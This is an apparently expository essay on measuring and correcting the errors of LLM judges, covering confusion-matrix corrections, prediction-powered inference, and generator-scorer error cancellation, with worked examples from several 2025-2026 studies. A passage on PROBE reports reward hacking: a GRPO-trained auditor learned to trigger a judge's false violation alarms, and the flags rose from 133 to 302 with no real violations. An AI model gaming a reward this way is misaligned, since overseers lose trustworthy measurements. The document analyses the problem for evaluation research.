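The judge's sensitivity is 38/42 (90.5%), and its specificity is 44/165 (26.7%). Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 38/159 (23.9%). Humans found violations in 20.3% of all items, so a flag from the judge makes a violation only slightly more likely. Sensitivity is high mostly because the judge flags most items, including 73% of those without a violation.

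The judge and the humans agreed on 82 of the 207 items. Chance agreement is

(159/207 × 42/207) + (48/207 × 165/207) = 0.341

and kappa is (0.396 − 0.341)/(1 − 0.341), or about 0.08. The two annotators reached 0.985 with each other. Their shared knowledge of the policies may have raised that figure, but it leaves little room to blame the judge's result on unclear definitions.

Precision was 65% for premium options, 18% for internal pricing and 12% for return flights. It was 0% for confirmation, and a missing confirmation is one of the most serious violations.

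Mishra and colleagues do not say how they chose the 208 items, so the 20.3% violation rate in this set may not be the rate across all conversations. If they included more flagged items than a random sample would contain, the true sensitivity would be lower and the true specificity higher. Precision would be less affected because it depends only on flagged items.

### Correcting the measured rate

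Solving the measured-rate formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. With the judge's measured rate of 76.8%, it gives

(0.768 + 0.267 − 1) / (0.905 + 0.267 − 1) ≈ 0.20

This matches the human rate, but the match isn't evidence that the correction works, because all the numbers come from the same 207 items. If the judge flagged 80% of a new set of conversations, the corrected rate would be about 39%, so a rise of 3.2 points in the measured rate would nearly double the estimate.

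This happens because the denominator, Youden's J, is only 0.171, and dividing by it magnifies every change in the numerator almost sixfold. True rates from 0% to 100% correspond to measured rates from 73.3% to 90.5%, so any measured rate below 73.3% gives a negative estimate.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Write p for the measured rate on n new items and t for the corrected rate. Let s be the sensitivity, estimated from a true cases, and c the specificity, estimated from b non-cases. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

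[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/a] / (s + c − 1)²

Their full method also adjusts the counts for small samples. With PROBE's counts and 10,000 new items, of which 80% are flagged, it gives an interval from 8% to 81%. Having the judge score more items would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 207 human labels.

If those 207 items were a random sample of the same conversations, the human labels alone would give an interval of about 15% to 26%. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming many human labels and unlimited judge scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to do better. Even at 90%, it does better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For rare behaviours, counting violations in a random human-labelled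 sample can therefore be better than using the same labels to correct a judge.

The correction is much more stable with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different peer reviewers as similar or not. Its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94, so a one-point change in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points. The confidence intervals account for the choice of papers and the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy, but they assume this accuracy is the same across all 65,704 pairs.

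Even a reasonably accurate judge can be hard to correct when there are few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. One dataset had only three human-labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

A judge that misses most violations can make the measured violation rate far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge finds a fifth of all violations and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is five times the measured one. But if it flags nothing, the corrected rate is also zero, however low its sensitivity, and only human review can show what it missed.

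### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many judge scores with a few human labels is prediction-powered inference. It uses the labelled items to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the unlabelled items. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled items − average of (judge's label − human label) on labelled items

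Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In PROBE, the judge flagged 117 more of the 207 items than the humans did, an average error of 56.5 percentage points. If it flagged 80% of 10,000 unlabelled items, the estimated violation rate would be 80 − 56.5 = 23.5%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled items − judge's rate on labelled items)

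Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For PROBE's counts, the best value is about 0.15, which gives 20.3 + 0.15 × 3.2 = 20.8%. The table compares the methods on the same 10,000 items, treating the 207 labelled ones as a random sample.

| Method | Estimated violation rate | Approximate 95% interval |
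|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 80% | 79% to 81% |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 39% | 8% to 81% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23.5% | 16% to 31% |
| PPI++ | 20.8% | 15% to 26% |
| Human labels alone | 20.3% | 15% to 26% |

The raw rate is the worst estimate but has the narrowest interval, because its interval ignores the judge's errors. The PPI++ interval is barely narrower than the one from human labels alone. The 10,000 judge verdicts add about as much precision as six more human labels would. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would add more precision than doubling the number of human labels.

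The correction and prediction-powered inference give such different estimates because they make different assumptions about the extra 3.2 points in the judge's rate. The correction treats them as a real increase in violations, while prediction-powered inference allows for chance variation, which could easily shift the rate by three points in a random sample of 207 items. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance in large samples from the same source.

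But labelled items often come from an earlier evaluation in which the true rate was different. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is still valid then, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the true rate had risen to 39%, PROBE's judge would flag about 80% of items, and prediction-powered inference would still return 23.5%.

Neither method makes it safe to reuse one set of labels for two target models. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the judge's accuracy widened that false deficit to 33.0 points. With a separate estimate for each model, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval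 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals, and saying whether the compared models share human labels. A report should also state which sources of uncertainty its intervals cover. If J is low, or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

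### Training the auditor on the judge's mistakes

These corrections estimate a rate from transcripts that already exist. If training also uses a judge's verdicts in the generator's reward, the judge's mistakes can change which transcripts the generator produces. Training makes high-reward messages more likely, whether the reward came from a real violation or a false alarm. If false alarms are easier to trigger than real violations, training can favour them.

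PROBE's confirmation policy met these conditions. A missing confirmation had the highest severity, so a false alarm could score as high as a real violation and eight times as high as a missed premium offer. A real violation required the agent to change a booking without permission, and the agent rarely changed anything. In 50 test conversations with one trained auditor, the agent made 461 searches but only six holds and three bookings.

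Mishra and colleagues counted the judge's confirmation flags at successive checkpoints (versions of the auditor saved during training). With a training method called GRPO, the flags rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule that looks for booking changes without prior confirmation found no violation in any of them. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

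Longer conversations could explain part of the rise, because PROBE increased the maximum length from four turns to 14 during training. However, auditors trained on the same schedule with another method, DPO, showed no similar increase. GRPO uses how far each message's reward is from the group average, while DPO uses only which message scored best and which worst, so GRPO could be more responsive to large false rewards. But DPO would still learn from a false alarm that put a message first. Mishra and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the difference between the methods could also be specific to these runs.

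A human check before training could not have ruled out this problem, because the auditor's messages change as it learns. The maze robot's search had caused a similar gap between predicted and real error. Comparing the judge with a trusted rule or fresh human labels at several checkpoints can reveal such a gap.

Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with fixed rules and rescored the auditors. Their main measure is coverage, the share of the 20 policies that the agent breaks at least once in 50 conversations. Coverage for the best trained auditors fell from 60% to 55%, or from 12 policies to 11, because the confirmation policy no longer counted as broken. Coverage for an untrained 30-billion-parameter auditor stayed at 35%, and the ranking of methods did not change.

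Coverage changed little partly because it counts each policy only once and the judge had scored only four of them, so the judge's false alarms could have added at most 20 percentage points. False alarms can inflate counts of violations much more. With the judge included, the final GRPO auditor produced 1,176 flags per 100 conversations. In a separate test of the reward settings, a GRPO auditor scored only by rules produced 144. Judge error may not explain the whole difference, because the auditors came from different tests and the rules may miss violations that require interpretation.

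Rescoring corrected the results, but the auditors had still been trained on a faulty reward. Mishra and colleagues did not retrain them for flight booking using the rules alone, so it isn't known whether they would have found more violations that way. In a second environment, τ-bench, the scorer used fixed rules and simple heuristics, with no judge. Training raised the number of violations in 50 conversations from 13 to 29, and the number of policies broken from two to three out of ten. The benefit of training therefore doesn't depend entirely on the judge's mistakes.

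The rule-based scores also allow a fairer comparison with simpler generators. An untrained model that played a cooperative customer and tried to complete each trip reached 60% coverage, one policy more than the best trained auditors. By completing bookings, it exposed a policy on disclosing fares and refunds that the trained auditors had missed. Its lead could be due to chance, because repeated tests of the same auditor varied by one policy, but the result suggests that the trained auditors have no clear advantage in coverage over an ordinary simulated user.

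### How the prompts affect the judge's accuracy

A scorer's accuracy can also change when its verdicts play no part in training. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. Each of its 270 scenarios has five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and the fifth makes a legitimate request. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused.

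Three people labelled a sample of about 200 responses for each version. Overall, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.857, but agreement varied considerably between versions. The last column shows how often two annotators agreed on average, calculated from the published share of unanimous labels.

| Version | Writer | Judge agrees with majority | Kappa | Two annotators agree |
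|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | Researchers | 87.5% | 0.616 | 86.3% |
| Overt | Claude Fable 5, from Most Overt | 93.0% | 0.858 | 95.0% |
| Covert | Researchers | 77.7% | 0.545 | 84.8% |
| Most Covert | Claude Fable 5, from Covert | 96.5% | 0.910 | 96.0% |
| Benign | Researchers | 99.0% | 0.870 | 98.7% |

Agreement was lowest for the Covert prompts but highest, among the four misconduct versions, for the Most Covert prompts, so it did not fall steadily as the misconduct became less obvious. It was higher for the two misconduct versions rewritten by Claude Fable 5 than for the other two. Meguimtsop and colleagues had instructed Claude Fable 5 to make the requests more natural and action-oriented. It may be easier to tell whether a model complied when the prompt asks for a finished table row than when it asks how to present an incomplete result, though they did not test this explanation.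 Because agreement differed between the rewritten prompts and the others, a new way of writing prompts calls for a new check of the judge.

People also found the Covert responses harder to label, but that explains only part of the judge's difficulty. Two annotators agreed with each other on 84.8% of those responses, while the judge agreed with the human majority on 77.7%. On the Most Overt prompts, the judge did about as well as the people. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with GPT-5.5 on 92.4% of Covert responses but matched the human majority on only 76.6%. Comparing the judges only with each other would have made them look much more reliable than they were.

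The overall kappa also makes the judge look better. Agreement of 90.8% and a kappa of 0.857 imply chance agreement of about 36%, but chance agreement is about 50% or more when two raters choose between the same two labels at similar rates. The calculation therefore seems to count compliance and refusal on benign prompts as separate categories. The judge could not confuse these with the other categories because it used a different grading prompt for benign requests. On the four misconduct versions alone, agreement was 88.7%, and kappa would be about 0.77 at most.

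The judge's uneven accuracy affects some of SciIntBench's comparisons more than others. The judge recorded refusals for 79.4% of Most Overt prompts, 55.5% of Overt, 45.4% of Covert and 28.3% of Most Covert. The gap between the two extremes is far larger than the judge's disagreement with people could explain. But the Overt and Covert rates differ by only 10 points, and the judge disagreed with the human majority on 22% of the Covert responses. If most of those errors went in one direction, correcting them could reverse the order of the two rates.

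## Testing the pipeline with cases whose answer is known in advance

Human labels are slow to collect, and a new kind of prompt may need new ones. Some researchers instead build test cases whose correct answer they set themselves, as Gupta and colleagues did when they instructed models to show a quirk. *Generative-Evaluative Agreement* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test of this kind for adaptive exams, which give students harder or easier tasks depending on their earlier scores. If a language model writes a new task for every student, developers can't first try each task on the 50 to 200 people that ordinary calibration requires. They can simulate students instead, but the same model may then both write and score the simulated answers.

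### Recovering the intended level

Generative-Evaluative Agreement is the degree to which the scorer recovers the skill level that the generator aimed for. If x is the intended level and r is a response written for that level, the condition is

E[score(r) | r ~ generate(x)] ≈ x

Responses written for level x should receive an average score close to x. Lee, Wang and colleagues measure this with the Pearson correlation between intended levels and scores, and with the bias (the average score minus the average intended level). They propose a correlation above 0.7 for detailed reports on a student's skills and above 0.4 for choosing between an easier and a harder path.

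The experiment used 150 imaginary students, each with a level from 0 to 1 for each of 24 programming skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a student's profile and a Python assignment, then wrote code to match the profile, with deliberate mistakes and omissions where the student was weak. The same model then scored the code against a rubric. Six assignments per student gave 7,788 pairs of intended level and score.

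The correlation was 0.698, so the scores captured about half of the variance in the intended levels (0.698² ≈ 0.49). The bias was +0.059. When Lee, Wang and colleagues converted both numbers to eight named proficiency levels, the two matched exactly in only 34.8% of pairs. Results also varied widely by skill:

| Programming skill | Correlation | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a value before storing it | 0.88 | +0.10 |
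| Sharing a variable across a class | 0.83 | +0.26 |
| Defining a subclass | 0.47 | +0.25 |
| Replacing an inherited method | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| Using one method on several types of object | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Agreement was high for skills that leave obvious evidence in the code and close to zero for some that involve design choices. The skill of sharing a variable across a class easily passes the threshold for detailed reporting, but its scores were 0.26 too high on a 0-to-1 scale.

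The overestimates were largest for the weakest students. Code that was meant to show no command of a skill scored about 0.20 on average. Lee, Wang and colleagues think this is partly because Sonnet struggles to write incompetent code and partly because it favours its own work when scoring. Nobody scored the code by hand, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Other research makes the first one plausible. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), a study of more than 20 models found that telling them to act as low-, average- or high-proficiency examinees did not reliably make them perform at those levels. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), 21.5% of people's responses on a scale of computer skills fell in the lowest category, compared with 0.2% of responses from personas played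 by language models.

### How two errors can cancel

Write q for the level that a fair expert would give the response and y for the scorer's level. The error that the test measures has two parts:

y − x = (q − x) + (y − q)

The generator's error is q − x, and the scorer's is y − q. The generation gap and selection gap can't be negative, but these errors can have opposite signs. Suppose levels run from 1 to 10 and the generator aims for level 4:

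| Level of the response | Level from the scorer | Generator's error | Scorer's error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the generator writes at level 6 and the scorer rates it as level 4. The check passes because level 4 was the intended level. If the same thing happens at every intended level from 1 to 8, the correlation is 1 and the bias is 0, even though both stages are always off by two levels.

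The problem appears when real students replace the simulated ones, because the generator's error disappears and the scorer's remains. A student at level 6 gets a 4, and a student at level 4 gets a 2. In the second row, the check fails even though the scorer would score real students correctly. Good agreement is necessary for trusting the simulation, as Lee, Wang and colleagues argue, but poor agreement doesn't show that the scorer is bad.

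They think complete cancellation is unlikely because the model would need to have exactly the same misconception in both roles, and the roles use different prompts, which lead the model through different computations. They also cite earlier evidence that models are inconsistent between generating and evaluating.

This argument underestimates the risk in two ways. The misconception doesn't have to be exactly the same, because partial cancellation also misleads. In the third row, the generator is wrong by two levels and the check shows an error of one. Cancellation also doesn't require two separate mistakes that happen to match. Let g(x) be the quality that the model associates with level x. It writes a response of quality g(x), then scores the response by finding the level that it associates with that quality:

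g⁻¹(g(x)) = x

A model that both writes and scores the test cases will recover the intended level even if it associates the wrong quality with each level, as long as it associates a different quality with each one. For example, a model that treats level-6 work as typical of level 4 will write level-6 work when asked for level 4, then score it as a 4. Using different prompts for writing and scoring may stop the two errors from cancelling, but they are more likely to cancel when one model does both.

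Sonnet's bias of +0.059 shows that any cancellation was incomplete, but the separate errors could still have been large. The code might have been 0.06 too good and the scoring accurate, or the code 0.26 too good and the scoring 0.20 too harsh. Self-preference would work against cancellation by making the scorer more lenient. More detailed rubrics, the main remedy that Lee, Wang and colleagues propose, may make the model more accurate in both roles, but if it misreads a criterion, it will probably misread it in both.

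This could happen with the medical errors that Mancoridis and Hitzig studied. In triage, a common error is to give broadly correct advice but leave out the warning signs that call for urgent care. A model that doesn't treat those signs as essential can omit them from its answer and then approve the answer as complete.

Lee, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that shared distortions could hide bias and that measuring this risk requires human-scored responses. Their experiment had no human check. They recommend a pilot with 10 to 20 real students before anyone uses the exam.

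### Using a different model as the scorer

They also recommend, but did not test, a scorer from another model family. Using one should reduce self-preference, but models from different companies often learn from similar data and can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers when they would have made the same error, which inflates the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

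Changing provider may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading judges from different providers were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

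*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Both tended to place work at a lower level than human raters did, and an error in that direction would hide a generator's overshoot. Possible causes include shared training, unstated conventions in the rubric and a tendency to avoid the top levels. These four studies mostly compare scorers with one another, so they make it plausible that a generator's errors and a scorer's errors cancel out, but they don't show how often this happens.

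Swapping models can show whether the generator or the scorer causes a change in the measured error. When Lee, Wang and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the bias rose from about +0.06 to +0.31, but they had changed both roles at once. Testing all four pairings of Sonnet and Haiku would help to separate the two effects. It still couldn't reveal an error that both models share, which can only be found with an answer from outside the models. For example, if each model's error as a generator were 0.2 higher and its error as a scorer 0.2 lower, the sums for all four pairings would stay the same.

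### Testing the scorer alone with deliberate errors

Testing the scorer alone on items with known answers avoids cancellation, because the evaluator establishes each item's correct label directly instead of relying on a generator to follow instructions. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. Its pipeline uses a language model to simulate software tools, such as a flight-booking service, so that developers can train agents on them. A judge reads the tool's description, the agent's call and the simulated response, and decides whether the response is correct. The pipeline then removes tools that the model can't simulate reliably.

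The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%. Only 200 of the 698 were stress tests, in which Castellani and colleagues paired calls with correct or deliberately wrong responses and verified the labels by hand. The other 498 were ordinary simulator responses, which a program could check because the tool's data already contained the right output. About 98% of those responses were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 98% on them.

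Sensitivity, the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects, is more informative here. The November 2025 version of *SynthTools* reports that the judge never accepted a wrong response. The stress tests contained roughly 130 to 150 wrong responses, two or three for every correct one, so the judge's sensitivity to constructed errors is probably above 97%. But the 498 ordinary responses contained only about ten errors. Even if the judge caught all ten, its true sensitivity to natural errors could be as low as 70%. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because that version lists nine mistakes by the judge, but 680 correctly judged cases imply 18.

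Constructed errors may also be easier to catch. Castellani and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions on hand-made examples of similar mistakes. Two of their three types of constructed error involved an invalid call that the simulator mishandled, such as a request whose start date falls after its end date. Among the simulator's natural mistakes, a later version of the paper gives a different mix:

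| Natural mistake by the simulator | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports an error for a valid call | 58.3% |
| Gives the right status but the wrong content | 31.5% |
| Accepts an invalid call | 10.0% |

This matters because overall sensitivity depends on how common each type of error is:

overall sensitivity = sum of (share of each error type × sensitivity to that type)

Suppose a judge catches 60% of wrong-content errors and all errors of other kinds. If wrong content makes up 10% of the constructed errors, the judge's sensitivity in the test is 96%. At the natural share of 31.5%, it falls to 87%. The real share could be higher, because the table includes only errors that the judge caught. Checking a sample of accepted responses by hand would show whether the judge overlooks a particular kind of error.

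Castellani and colleagues also tested the simulator separately, on 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as ordinary programs. The simulated response matched the program's in 151 of 161 calls. Many of the ten mismatches arose because the simulator checked conditions in a different order from the program. In one case, the simulator reported that a sender or receiver didn't exist, while the program reported that the inbox was full.

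Finally, they trained Qwen3 models on data from the whole pipeline, and the models improved on several tool-use benchmarks. This end-to-end check shows that the data were useful, but not how much the judge's filtering contributed.

### The case for end-to-end checks

A test with a known answer is stronger evidence when it tests the system as people will use it and takes the answer from outside the pipeline. The training test in *SynthTools* meets both conditions well. It measures how much agents improve after training, which matters more to a developer who wants better agents than the judge's accuracy does. *Generative-Evaluative Agreement* meets them poorly, because the real exam has no simulated students and the answer key consists of instructions to the generator.

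End-to-end checks can also take less work. One known outcome per case may replace separate labels for the candidate and the score, and Lee, Wang and colleagues needed no human labels. This advantage disappears when outcomes take a lot of work to obtain. In the study by Si and colleagues, carrying out a single research idea took about 100 hours, so checking a ranker against expert reviews takes far less work than carrying out the ideas to get results.

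Testing the whole pipeline can also catch problems that arise only when its stages interact, as when PROBE's auditor learned to trigger its judge's false alarms. This advantage over testing the scorer alone is smaller if evaluators keep testing the scorer on the generator's latest output instead of on old or borrowed material.

### The case for checking each stage

Checking generation and scoring separately shows which stage is at fault. For the skill of using one method on several types of object, Sonnet's correlation of −0.03 could mean that it wrote similar code at every level, which calls for a better simulation, or that it couldn't tell the levels apart, which calls for a better scorer. But separate checks need a trusted measure of the generated work. Where experts barely agree on quality, as with the unfiltered research proposals in TASTE, a later outcome may be a more reliable standard.

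Separate checks also expose errors that cancel out, such as false alarms and missed cases that balance to give the correct overall rate. These errors do little harm if users need only a total and nothing in the pipeline changes. They become harmful when someone relies on individual verdicts, applies the pipeline to different material, or removes a stage, as happens when real students replace simulated ones.

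The third advantage is that evaluators can replace one stage without losing all the evidence about the other. In the example with cancelling errors, replacing the harsh scorer with an accurate one would turn a passing check into an error of +2. An evaluator with only the end-to-end results would probably blame the new scorer. Separate results for each stage would show that the generator was already wrong. Evaluators who replaced the generator would still need to recheck the scorer.

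*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches in a test of teamwork skills. People worked on a group task with AI teammates, and a Gemini model scored their conversations. Two expert raters agreed with each other at kappas of 0.45 to 0.64, and the automated scorer agreed with them about as well. The researchers then had Gemini play participants at set skill levels, with 100 conversations per level. The scorer recovered those levels more accurately when one model controlled all the teammates and steered the conversation towards the skill being tested than when the teammates acted independently.

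The human ratings also helped calibrate the scorer, so it is less likely to share the simulated participants' mistaken idea of a level. However, nearly all the steered conversations with simulated participants contained enough evidence for a score, compared with 85% to 92% of those with people. Globerson and colleagues call the simulated conversations "a bit too ideal". A scorer that works on human conversations may therefore behave differently on simulated ones.

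One set of human scores can serve both kinds of check if experts score a sample of the pipeline's own responses without seeing the intended level or the automated score. Each response then has values for x, q and y. In the example, the experts would give the response a 6, which shows that the generator's error of +2 and the scorer's error of −2 cancel to give a measured error of zero.
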